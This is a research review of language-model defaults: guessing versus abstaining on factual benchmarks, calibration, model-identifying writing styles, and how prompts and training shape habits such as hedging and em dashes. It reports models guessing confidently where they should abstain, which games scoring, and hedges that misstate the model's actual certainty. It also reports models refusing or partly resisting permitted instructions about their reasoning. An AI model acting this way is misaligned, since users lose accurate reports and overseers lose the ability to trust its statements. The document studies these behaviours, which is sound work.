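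Tests for hallucination already exist, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a developer who does well on them can still fall behind on the many tests where abstaining loses points. They contrast this with chatbots' former overuse of "Certainly" as an opening word, which a single test can discourage because dropping the word doesn't lower the score on any other test. They propose changing how the main tests are scored, and at least one prominent ranking has moved in that direction. According to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis's overall index includes a test of recalling facts without guessing.

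Search and longer reasoning reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues note, for example, that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably, while the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 doesn't. But whenever a search finds nothing, the same scoring still rewards a guess.

A more serious objection is that answers aren't just right, wrong or "I don't know". The researchers accept this, but say that three categories are still better than two. The new scoring would do little for hedging, because "I think it's Paris" and "It's Paris" earn the same points with or without a penalty for errors. It would give developers a reason to replace some guesses with abstentions, but not to add "I think" to uncertain answers.

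Stating the threshold in the prompt also means that the test no longer measures how a model behaves by default. A model could learn to follow "answer only if you are 90% confident" and still guess whenever the prompt doesn't mention confidence. Kalai and colleagues propose stating it because no single model can be best at every unstated threshold. Their proposal would show whether a model can judge what it knows, but developers would still have to decide how sure it should be before answering an ordinary question.

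### Training on right answers

If scoring by right answers alone encourages unjustified confidence, reinforcement learning with such a reward should worsen calibration. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*. They trained a probe to estimate how likely the model was to reach the right answer from its internal activations. On five sets of mathematics problems, training on correctness alone raised average accuracy from 54.3% to 62.1%, but it also raised average calibration error from 0.101 to 0.130.

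Most of that rise occurred because the model became more accurate than its estimated confidence implied. The part of the error due to overconfidence stayed almost the same on average (0.066 before and 0.065 after). Overconfidence clearly grew only on the hardest problems, from the AIME mathematics competition, where it rose from 0.155 to 0.195 on the 2025 set. On tests of coding, logic and science, the same training lowered calibration error, in logic from 0.336 to 0.154. The argument about guessing therefore fits the hardest mathematics problems but not the results in general.

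Wang and colleagues then added a second reward, which was larger when the probe's confidence was higher at promising stages of the reasoning than at unpromising ones. On the mathematics problems, calibration error fell to 0.091 and accuracy was almost unchanged at 61.8%.

Another method rewards the percentage the model states. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c for the stated confidence, the reward is

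y − λ(y − c)²

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty is smallest when c = p, so honesty about confidence pays in theory. The results were mixed. On the easier MATH-500 problems the calibration error was only 0.065, the lowest of the methods compared, but the average over the five mathematics sets was 0.189, and on the coding, logic and science tests the error ranged from 0.218 to 0.562. These figures compare stated percentages with confidence read by a probe, so part of the difference may come from the measurement.

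### How often models guessed in late 2026

Results from AA-Omniscience show that not all models guess, even if every developer faces the same tests. The test, by Jackson and colleagues, has 6,000 factual questions in six subject areas.

In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Its article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These rates may be lower because the test's prompt includes the advice that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

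Rates have also changed quickly within one company. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro guessed on 88% of the questions it didn't get right, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* puts the rate for that model's successor at about 50%. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% came less than a year after Gemini 3 Pro's 88%.

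Guessing less can raise a model's score as much as knowing more. Gemini 3 Pro's overall score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was 13. With its guessing rate of 88%, that implies about 54% right and 41% wrong. If it had given the same right answers but had a guessing rate of 4%, it would have scored about 52. The real gain would be smaller, because some of the guesses it gave up would have been right.

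A low guessing rate is little evidence of knowledge. On a leaderboard published after the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jackson and colleagues list the lowest guessing rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, 67%, and an overall score of 43, one point behind the leader. It must have been wrong on about 24% of the questions, a guessing rate of about 73%.

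Some of that guessing is sensible under the test's rules. The test deducts one point for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% sure. If a model is 60% sure of each of 100 answers and gives them all, it can expect 60 right and 40 wrong, a net gain of 20 points. Its guessing rate on those questions is still 100% because it never abstains, so the rate alone doesn't distinguish reasonable risks from wild guesses.

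Developers' own figures may not be comparable either. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI first listed a "hallucination rate" of 4.2% in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% within hours. OpenAI also lowered the figure for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. These numbers don't contradict the 59% for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, because that figure comes from a different measure with the same name.

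Guessing rates among leading models range from 4% to 59%, so neither pretraining nor competing on the same tests makes a high rate unavoidable. These rates don't show what the developers of the more cautious models did differently. They may have used more "I don't know" labels, rewarded abstention in reinforcement learning or corrected their reward models, but the models also differ in size and in how long they reason. Separating these causes would require comparing versions of one model that differ in only one of these ways.

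## A recognisable style across different prompts

A model has a consistent style if certain features recur in its writing across topics and tasks and help distinguish it from other models. For example, a model might open recipes, history answers and coding advice with "Certainly!" Giving the answer first and hedging could also be part of such a style, but most researchers who study style measure word use, grammar and formatting.

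A model with a consistent style still changes much of its wording when it answers the same prompt twice, but its two replies resemble each other more than they resemble another model's. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how much the words of two replies to the same prompt overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. Two replies from one model scored 0.66 on average, and replies from two different models scored 0.50.

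Style is also separate from quality, because a model may use the same stock phrases in good and bad answers. When a user asks for a reply in the voice of a pirate, the reply shows what the model can do on request, which may be very different from how it normally writes.

### Identifying a model from its text

Sun and colleagues gave the same prompts to five chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The topic of a reply therefore didn't reveal which model wrote it. They trained a classifier on 10,000 replies from each model and tested it on another 1,000 from each. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

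The features also recurred across different kinds of prompt. When the researchers trained classifiers on four smaller open models' replies to one collection of prompts and tested them on replies to another, accuracy was between 88% and 99%. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* had reported similar consistency in 2024 and proposed treating each model as an author. Decoding settings mattered much less. A classifier trained to identify which of two sampling methods had produced a reply from the same model was right at most 59.6% of the time, where chance is 50%.

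To find out what the classifier relied on, Sun and colleagues altered the replies and trained new classifiers on the altered versions.

| Text given to the classifier | Five chatbots (chance 20%) | Four base models (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Formatting only, with the words masked | 73.1% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% | 71.7% |
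| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | 44.7% |

Word choice is nearly enough to identify a chatbot, since shuffling the words lowers accuracy by only about eight points. But accuracy also stays above 91% after paraphrase and translation, which replace most of the original words. Some of the remaining signal must therefore be content, such as which points a reply includes and how much detail it gives. Even with summaries, accuracy was 48% of the way from chance to perfect, compared with 96% for the original replies. The 97.1% therefore reflects what the models write about a prompt as well as how they write it.

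Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. The classifier was right 59.8% of the time when distinguishing between four sizes of Qwen2.5, compared with 25% by chance.

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 open models almost no prompt, only openings such as "Actually," or a lone punctuation mark, and collected 256,000 continuations. A classifier identified the model's family in 80.4% of cases and the exact model in 49.6%. Always guessing "Qwen" would get the family right about 44% of the time, because seven of the 16 models are Qwen models. Random guessing would get the exact model right about 6% of the time.

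Much of this signal comes from topic. More than half of the texts from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models were about programming or mathematics, while the Llama models wrote literature more often than anything else. The classifier used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content as well as its wording, so it could pick up these differences in topic. Kwon and Zou also left out the chat template, the markers that normally identify a user's message. With the template in place, the models often just responded by asking what the user wanted to discuss. Their result shows that each family has its own habits when almost nothing constrains it, but it is weaker evidence of a writing style than the test with matched prompts.

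### How the writing differs from people's

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, used 66 of Biber's grammatical and rhetorical features to compare the writing of GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four Llama 3 models with human writing. They gave each model about 500 words of a human text and asked it to write 500 more in the same style. A classifier using only these features identified the correct source out of seven 66% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. Most of its errors were between two sizes of the same model, and it labelled only 4.2% of the models' texts as human.

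GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring") at 5.3 times the human rate, and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 2.1 times. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. Some such words would be unremarkable in fiction, but the models also used them in kinds of text where people rarely do. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) also found repeated stock phrases, counting "one of the most" 2,787 times in its large collection of model texts and 870 times in the human one.

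These habits persisted even though the models were told to match the human style. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) likewise reports that prompting reduces some of the differences only slightly.

The benchmark by Milička and colleagues, which also uses continuations, covers 16 models and scores them on Biber's six dimensions. In English, most models shifted in similar directions. Their texts became more informational and less conversational, and they spelled out references that a human writer would have left the reader to infer from the situation. The models reproduced narrative style fairly well. Temperature had no systematic effect.

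Milička and colleagues describe a consensus in earlier research that there is no single "AI language", because chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini each have their own style. Their own results qualify this, since models can differ enough for a classifier to tell them apart and still depart from human writing in the same general direction.

A model's apparent style may also come partly from hidden instructions. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a leaked copy of ChatGPT's long system prompt, its writing resembled that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o more than its own writing under a short prompt.

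The drift was larger in Czech, which makes up much less of the training data than English. The best Czech score, from Claude 3 Opus, was close to 40, about as far from human writing as the worst English scores. The two scales aren't quite comparable, though. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025), the Czech collection has 676 texts and its analysis uses eight dimensions, while the English collection has 500 texts and its analysis uses six. Those differences could raise the Czech scores by about a third, too little to explain the whole gap.

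A long human opening gives a model a style to copy. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, instead described a situation, such as an online forum for short stories, and left the model to work out the appropriate style. They tested seven open models on five registers, meaning varieties of language tied to a situation: conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, stories and news. Using 67 of Biber's features, they calculated how similar any two texts are, and then

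distance² = S(human, human) + S(model, model) − 2 × S(human, model)

where S is the average similarity over all pairs of texts from the two groups. If human texts have an average similarity of 0.60 to one another, model texts 0.70, and a human and a model text 0.55, the result is 0.60 + 0.70 − 1.10 = 0.20. Two groups with the same mix of features would score 0.

The distance between two samples of human texts was rarely more than about 0.0025, and every model was further than that from the human texts in every register. Qwen models came closest in conversation, stories and news, while the fully open-source Apertus 70B came closest in academic introductions and how-to articles. In every register except conversation, the models' texts generally varied less than the human ones. Rewording the prompts, which the researchers tried only for conversation, changed the distances but not the models'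 ranking.

Nieth and colleagues found that models of the same family clustered even when their sizes differed greatly. They say the cause could be the training data, the training method or the design of the network, and that their comparison can't separate these. In the English benchmark by Milička and colleagues, models from one company usually didn't cluster, perhaps because they came from different generations.

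### Before and after instruction training

The differences from human writing grow after pretraining. Reinhart and colleagues found that the Llama 3 base models used most features at close to human rates, while the instruction-trained versions differed much more. In the English benchmark, the base version of Llama 3.1 had the best overall score, and its drift was about as large as the difference between the two halves of a human text. The instruction-trained version failed completely on some texts.

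Each pair of Llama models shares its pretraining, so later training must have caused most of this change. In the benchmark, the extra instruction that the trained version received could account for some of it. Meta doesn't document the later training in enough detail to show whether the example replies, the human ratings or something else caused the change. Comparisons between finished models such as GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen show even less about causes.

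### Passing on a style through fine-tuning

Sun and colleagues ran two experiments that come much closer to isolating the effect of the training data. In the first, they fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models' outputs apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. The shared data removed most of the difference between them.

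In the second experiment, they fine-tuned two copies of the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, one on replies from Llama's instruction-trained version and the other on replies from Gemma's. Both sets of replies answered the same prompts. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. Since the copies had the same pretraining and prompts, the difference came from the replies. As the LIMA experiment also suggested, fine-tuning data can set a model's style without supplying most of its knowledge.

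A style acquired this way can survive further training. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, studied distillation, in which a "student" model trains on a "teacher" model's replies. Their method ignores vocabulary:

1. Replace each word with its part of speech, so that "The dog barked loudly" becomes article, noun, verb, adverb.
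2. Count every run of three to five parts of speech, and average the counts for each possible teacher.
3. Discard the patterns that all the possible teachers use at similar rates.
4. Measure how far the student's replies are from each teacher's average, and adjust for how close other models are to that teacher.

The adjusted score is

z = (student's distance − other candidates' average distance) / spread of the other candidates' distances

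and the teacher with the lowest score is the best match. For example, if a student's distance from DeepSeek-R1 is 0.30, the other candidates' average distance is 0.45 and the spread is 0.10, then z = −1.5.

Jang and colleagues tested two models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's replies and 12 descendants that other groups had trained further. Their method identified R1 as the teacher of all 14 on both mathematics and conversational prompts, including the ten descendants that had gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without seeing any more of R1's replies. It didn't identify R1 as the teacher of the two base models they all came from, so the pattern must have appeared after the base models were trained. But the signal is clear only over many replies. On a single prompt, R1 was the closest match between 71% and 85% of the time.

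A student model can pick up a style that its teacher uses only because it was instructed to. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, instructed to write only in Spanish, taught a smaller model to answer science questions. The student learned to write in Spanish in every version of the experiment except one, in which it trained on its own replies and was penalised mainly for words to which the teacher assigned low probability. That student could probably continue in English because the teacher still assigned reasonable probability to its English continuations. When the same penalty was applied to replies written by the teacher, the student did learn to write in Spanish.

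Some habits that a student model inherits from its teacher are easy to spot. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) examined 200 mathematics replies from Llama 3.3 70B and found numbered "Step" headings in every one, about seven per reply. The paper cites earlier work in which a customised prompt template kept such habits from passing to the student. A developer can therefore change what the student inherits by changing the replies in its training set, without changing the teacher.

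### When the reward changes the style

The training data isn't the only cause of style. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues compared methods for making a model more creative in *Creative Priming* (2026). They trained copies of Qwen3-8B with two kinds of reinforcement learning, DGRPO and DARLING, on the same set of about 21,000 prompts. Then they measured the copies' replies to 100 open-ended prompts.

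| Feature of the replies | Original model | DGRPO | DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 261 | 23 | 410 |
| Average words per sentence | 12.9 | 5.4 | 11.4 |
| Share with a list | 43% | 0.5% | 86% |
| Share with bold text | 81% | 0.5% | 88% |

Both rewards favoured good replies that differed from one another and from the original model's replies, and neither included an explicit term for length or lists. However, DGRPO gave almost full marks to any reply well above a fixed quality threshold, while DARLING's reward kept rising with the reward model's score. A short reply that was good enough could therefore do well under DGRPO, whereas DARLING gave more of an advantage to replies the reward model scored highly, possibly including long, formatted ones.

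Albalak and colleagues didn't test this explanation. DARLING also trained for five times as many passes through the prompts, so the reward wasn't the only difference. The experiment shows that the training method as a whole can transform a style while the starting model and the prompts stay the same. Because the mix of training data didn't vary, we can't tell from this experiment how the mix affects style.

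### Do answer order and hedging belong to one style?

Nobody seems to have tested whether answer order and hedging vary together. The nearest evidence on order concerns how replies open. A classifier that saw only the first token of a reply could name the right chatbot about half the time, and a model judge described ChatGPT's openings as setting the context and Claude's as more direct. But a recognisable opening, such as "Based on the text", need not contain the answer, so these findings don't measure how often either model answers first.

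The closest measure of hedging is the rate of downtoners, such as "barely" and "nearly", though it is imperfect because "nearly full" describes an amount and needn't express doubt. Reinhart and colleagues found that both GPT-4o models used downtoners more than people did and that all the Llama 3 models, including the base models, used them less. Llama's heavy use of participial clauses, by contrast, appeared only after instruction training. Different parts of a style can therefore arise at different stages of training, which makes it plausible that answer order and hedging do too.

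A first test would count how often a model answers first, how often it hedges, and how often it does both in the same reply. Suppose it answers first in 80% of its replies and hedges in 20%. If the two habits were unrelated, it would do both in 16%. A much lower figure would mean that it hedges less often when it answers first. Researchers would have to make this comparison within one kind of question, because difficult questions might encourage both hedging and reasoning first. To find out whether one habit affects the other, they could fine-tune two copies of a model on replies made of the same sentences, with the conclusion first for one copy and the reasoning first for the other, and then check whether the copies differ in how often they hedge.

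## Whether defaults survive a change of prompt

A user who dislikes the way a model answers can try to change it through the prompt. Whether that works depends on the habit and on the kind of change. Take a model that puts its conclusion first when a user asks "Is 1,001 a prime number?" Researchers can test how persistent that default is in four ways:

- **Rewording:** ask for the same thing in other words, such as "Tell me whether 1,001 is prime."
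- **Changing the setting:** keep the question, but tell the model that it is an employee answering its boss.
- **Asking for the opposite:** tell the model to give its reasons before its conclusion.
- **Continuing the conversation:** ask the question after fifty other exchanges.

A default can survive some changes of prompt but not others. For example, a model might give its answer first however the user words the question, but reason first when asked to.

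### Turning written reasoning off and on

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) is the clearest early test of an instruction that opposes a model's default. It uses 150 puzzles that each suggest a tempting wrong answer. In one, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the model must say when the cave was half full. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the correct answer is 59.

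When the prompt contained only the puzzle, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out reasoning before its answer in 97% of its replies and ChatGPT-4 in 84%. Both rates fell to 0% when the researchers added a request for the shortest possible answer, without an explanation.

Removing the written reasoning affected accuracy surprisingly little. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy changed by about 4 percentage points, which could be chance. ChatGPT-4's fell from 95% to 88%, and it gave the tempting wrong answer 10% of the time instead of never. The effect must depend on the problem, since "Let's think step by step" made a very large difference to the same company's chatbots on the yes/no questions about primes, senators and flights.

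The researchers also tried the reverse with an earlier model, GPT-3, which gave short answers to the puzzles and never wrote out its reasoning. Adding "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" raised the share of replies with written reasoning from 0% to 100%, but accuracy rose only from 5% to 28%. The tempting wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%, while other wrong answers rose from 15% to 43%. The added sentence changed the form of the replies, but most of the reasoning in them was bad.

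These results are now mainly of historical interest, because a current reasoning model given the same request for a short answer may still reason at length in its hidden channel. The request also ruled out any explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably the chatbots would have answered before explaining.

One researcher who wanted fine-tuned models to give bare answers reported that GPT-3.5 had a very strong tendency to write something like reasoning first, and used a different OpenAI model instead. This observation is informal and has no measured rate, but it suggests that a habit that disappears under a direct instruction may come back when the prompt doesn't rule it out.

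### The same instruction in other words

Jang, Ahn and Shin (2025), in *RCScore*, tested reworded instructions on ten open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model to solve a problem step by step and give the answer in a set format. They wrote this instruction as a statement, a question, an exclamation ("How important it is to solve the problem step by step!") and a command, and left the problem unchanged.

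The largest effect on accuracy was 16.7 percentage points, for Qwen2.5-72B on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, but that is only five of 30 problems. This result also came from random sampling, which can give different answers even to the same prompt. With greedy decoding, the effect on the same model was 6.7 points, or two problems.

The researchers then compared each model's replies to the four wordings. Their similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and averages three measures covering grammar, vocabulary and the order of ideas. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44 with sampling and 0.67 with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding should give the same reply to the same prompt every time, which would score about 1, so the rewording must account for nearly all of the gap between 0.67 and 1.

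A model's exact sentences therefore don't persist well across prompts, though classifiers can still recognise its style. The experiment can't show whether rewording changes the order of conclusion and reasoning, because all four versions asked for step-by-step solutions. Testing that would require prompts that vary in wording but don't mention the form of the answer.

### Answering a boss or a monarch

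Ulmer and colleagues tested whether models, like people, hedge more with someone of higher status. They asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles. The model played an employee trying to impress its boss, a suspect trying to dispel an interrogator's suspicion, or a citizen speaking to a monarch.

When the prompt assigned no roles, most of the models either didn't express their confidence or expressed it only in words or only in percentages. When the roles formed a strict hierarchy, such as citizen and monarch, they almost always expressed their confidence, often in both words and percentages.

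How well the models' expressed confidence matched their accuracy also changed with the roles. In some tests, a model used confident words only for right answers and hedges only for wrong ones. In others, it used confident words more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers measured this match with Yule's Y, and the most extreme scores may rest on only a handful of hedges.

Since the questions were identical, their difficulty can't explain the changes. But the role could have affected the answers as well as their wording. A model playing someone who wants to impress a boss might guess a specific name where it would otherwise have given a vague reply, and that would change its calibration even if it hedged as much as before.

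If a default is a mixture of sources, we should expect this sensitivity. A prompt that mentions a monarch resembles texts in which people speak deferentially and hedge in particular ways. But the roles also included goals, such as impressing the boss, so a model that sounds more certain in that role may just be following the instruction.

### More hedges, but in the right places?

Chatbots often hedge very little unless asked to. In a March 2025 test by the Columbia Journalism Review, cited by Ulmer and colleagues, ChatGPT had to identify news articles from short extracts. It was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its replies and never declined to answer. A prompt can easily make a chatbot hedge more, but the hedges are useful only if they appear in the doubtful answers.

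Yona and colleagues tested this with five models from the Gemini and GPT families. Their faithfulness score compares how decisive an answer sounds with how consistently the model gives it. To compare models fairly, they averaged the score over the full range of confidence, with equal weight for each level:

average faithfulness = mean over confidence levels c of (1 − |decisiveness − c|)

A model that never hedges scores c at each level, for an average of 0.5. The table shows results for the largest Gemini model and GPT-4 on two sets of factual questions. PopQA includes many obscure subjects, and Natural Questions consists of real users' queries.

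| Prompt | Gemini Ultra, PopQA | GPT-4, PopQA | Gemini Ultra, Natural Questions | GPT-4, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Less specific answer if unsure | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Hedge if unsure | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Hedge if unsure, with four examples | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Asking models to hedge helped in some cases, most of all for Gemini Ultra on PopQA. Adding examples of when to hedge erased Gemini Ultra's gain but improved GPT-4's score on the same questions.

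Even the 0.70 is weak evidence that Gemini Ultra hedged in the right places. A model that hedged every answer equally, with a decisiveness of 0.5, would score 0.75, because its average distance from c would be 0.25. Yet readers couldn't tell from its wording which answers were doubtful. A rise in the score can therefore come from hedging more often as well as more accurately. The researchers' plots are more informative because they show decisiveness against confidence for individual answers. The correlation was weak even in two of the best cases. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently, and stated others without hedging even though they kept changing them.

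The problem remains in newer models. Liu and Cohan prompted their 13 models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to hedge when uncertain. If a model uses "possibly" and "probably" for different levels of confidence, its average confidence should differ clearly between the two. The researchers measured the spread of these averages across hedges with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which ranged from 0.08 to 0.29. If the average confidence is 0.7, the standard deviation is between about 0.06 and 0.20, so the averages are fairly close together.

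Most models ranked their expressions of confidence in a similar order on different sets of questions, largely because the rankings included plain statements with no hedge. Without those statements, the average rank correlation between sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These two models seem to separate hedged statements from plain ones much more reliably than one hedge from another.

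Liu and Cohan also tried a "metacognitive" prompt, which tells a model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty. With this prompt, hedges became harder to tell apart by confidence in all four models they tested. The coefficient of variation fell from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Earlier research they cite found that the same kind of prompt brought models' wording, as people would read it, closer to the models' confidence. Both findings can be true, because replacing some unjustified flat statements with hedges gives readers a more accurate impression even when the hedges themselves are nearly interchangeable.

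Prompts seem to change how much doubt a model expresses more easily than they make that doubt accurate. The evidence for this is strongest when a model is choosing between hedges. It is weaker when the model is choosing whether to answer or abstain, since Kirichenko and colleagues improved abstention on unanswerable questions with a system prompt that described when to abstain.

### Style requests

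Current models usually adopt a format when the prompt asks for one. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) included 20 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they asked for a particular format. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each used the format on at least 18 of the 20 prompts that asked for it and on no more than 5 of the 20 that didn't. This was a small check within a study of other behavior, but the difference is too large to be chance.

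The models complied less when the request concerned reasoning or values. GPT-5 gave an answer but declined to share its reasoning on 99 of 100 prompts that pressed for it, while the other five models never did this in 500 replies. OpenAI tells developers who use its open models not to show users the raw chain of thought, so it may have trained GPT-5 to withhold its reasoning. If so, the default survives because OpenAI doesn't want users to override it.

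Some models also resisted prompts that told them to leave ethical concerns out of their reasoning. Out of 100 prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 complied with an objection on 17 and refused 8, while GPT-5 complied with an objection on 5 and refused 16. The other four models produced one refusal in total. The rate of partial compliance is less certain, because the judges, which were the same six models, agreed closely on whether a reply resisted the instruction but much less on whether it complied fully or partly.

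### Dashes that survive a ban

Some small habits are harder to suppress than a whole format. The best-known example is the em dash, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked models for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. One prompt said nothing about style, another prohibited Markdown (a syntax for headings, lists and bold text), and a third prohibited both Markdown and em dashes.

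| Em dashes per 1,000 words | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| No Markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| No Markdown or em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Telling GPT-4.1 not to use dashes removed two thirds of them, but it still wrote nearly four per 1,000 words. The same essays contained no headings, lists or bold text, so this wasn't a general failure to follow instructions. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 dashes per 1,000 words, with a range from 0.33 to 17.12.

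Part of the explanation may be how often each habit has a chance to appear. Each reply has only one opening, where the model either gives the answer or doesn't, but an essay has many places where a dash would fit. Suppose there are 50 such places and an instruction cuts the chance of a dash at each to 8%. The essay will still contain four dashes on average, with only about a 1.5% chance of containing none. An instruction about answer order with the same 8% failure rate would still work in most replies.

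Much of the text on sites such as GitHub is written in Markdown, which uses dashes to separate sections or mark list items. Freeburg proposes that models learn from such text to divide ideas with dashes, and that later training strengthens or weakens this habit. On this account, models told to avoid Markdown keep using em dashes because the em dash is also ordinary punctuation.

The evidence for the role of later training is better than the evidence for Markdown. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B wrote only 4 dashes in 8,186 words as a base model, well below the average for the human essays, and none after instruction training. There is therefore little sign of a strong habit from pretraining, at least in this family. Freeburg also discusses the rival explanation that models picked up the dash from digitised nineteenth-century books, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right. But GPT-5.4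 used few dashes without any instruction, which shows that a habit that was hard to change by prompting in one model need not persist in its successors.

### Long conversations

Much less is known about what happens to a default over a long conversation. Earlier turns could in principle strengthen or weaken it, because the model reads the whole conversation before each reply. If it has already put the answer first in twenty replies, the mixture account predicts that it will probably do so again. But if the user asked for reasons first at the start and the model complied, the same effect should help keep the new order in place.

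Examples in a single prompt can strongly affect a model's answers. When Hagendorff and colleagues put two solved puzzles before a new one of the same type, GPT-3's accuracy on one type rose from 2% to 92%. On another type, accuracy rose from 0% to 78% with about 30 examples. But those examples were near-copies of the test question, while the earlier turns of a real conversation may be unrelated to the next one.

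A model's hedging could also become more like the user's. Ulmer and colleagues cite a study by Sicilia and colleagues in which the uncertainty a user expressed influenced the uncertainty the model expressed.

Freeburg's longer essays are the closest thing to a direct measurement. When the requested length was 5,000 words, GPT-4.1 wrote 14.03 dashes per 1,000 words with no instruction and 6.97 with the ban, a reduction of about half, compared with two thirds in the short essays. Claude Opus 4.6 still wrote none. The GPT-4.1 result suggests that an instruction can become less effective as a reply gets longer, but it comes from only three topics and from single long replies rather than conversations. A proper test would put the same questions to a model at the first, tenth and fiftieth turn, with and without an instruction at the start.

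### Asking for a trait during training to keep it out of the default

The prompts in the training data also affect which habits become defaults. Two groups showed this independently in 2025 with a method they both call inoculation prompting. When the replies in fine-tuning examples contain an unwanted trait, the developer adds a request for that trait to the training prompts instead of rewriting the replies. The developer then leaves the request out when people use the model.

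In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with half the replies in Spanish and half in French. They then tested it on general conversation with prompts that didn't specify a language.

| Training prompts | Replies to new prompts |
|---|---|
| No language instruction | About 60% Spanish, 40% French |
| "You always speak in Spanish" added to the Spanish examples | French, never Spanish |
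| The equivalent instruction added to the French examples | Spanish, never French |

The replies were the same in all three versions, so the difference came entirely from the prompts. Someone counting only the replies in the training data would have predicted an even split each time. The default a model learns also depends on the requests in its training examples.

This is probably because the request leaves the model little to learn. If a model gives a Spanish reply a probability of 1% after an ordinary English question, the training error, −ln(0.01), is about 4.6, so training changes the model a lot. If the prompt includes a request for Spanish and the probability is already 95%, the error is only about 0.05. Tan and colleagues found support for this by teaching a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, while the equivalent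 prompt for "Alice", who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect.

The other group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this reasoning into a rough formula:

change in the default = k × (level of the trait in the training replies − level the original model shows when asked for it)

Here k measures how much of the effect carries over to prompts without the request. For example, suppose the training replies score 90 out of 100 for brevity, and the original model scores 40 by default and 85 when the prompt asks for a brief reply. Ordinary training could raise the default score by 50 points, to 90. If the training prompts include the request, the replies score only 5 points above what the model already does, so with k = 0.9 the default would rise by only 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points.

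Wichers and colleagues tested the method by training GPT-4.1 mini on replies that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brief replies, the model became almost as playful as it did with ordinary training but learned almost none of the brevity. The method failed on replies that were both empathetic and playful. Asking for playfulness kept the model from learning it, but also kept the model from learning empathy, probably because the original model's playful replies were already fairly empathetic. A developer may therefore be unable to separate two traits that usually occur together.

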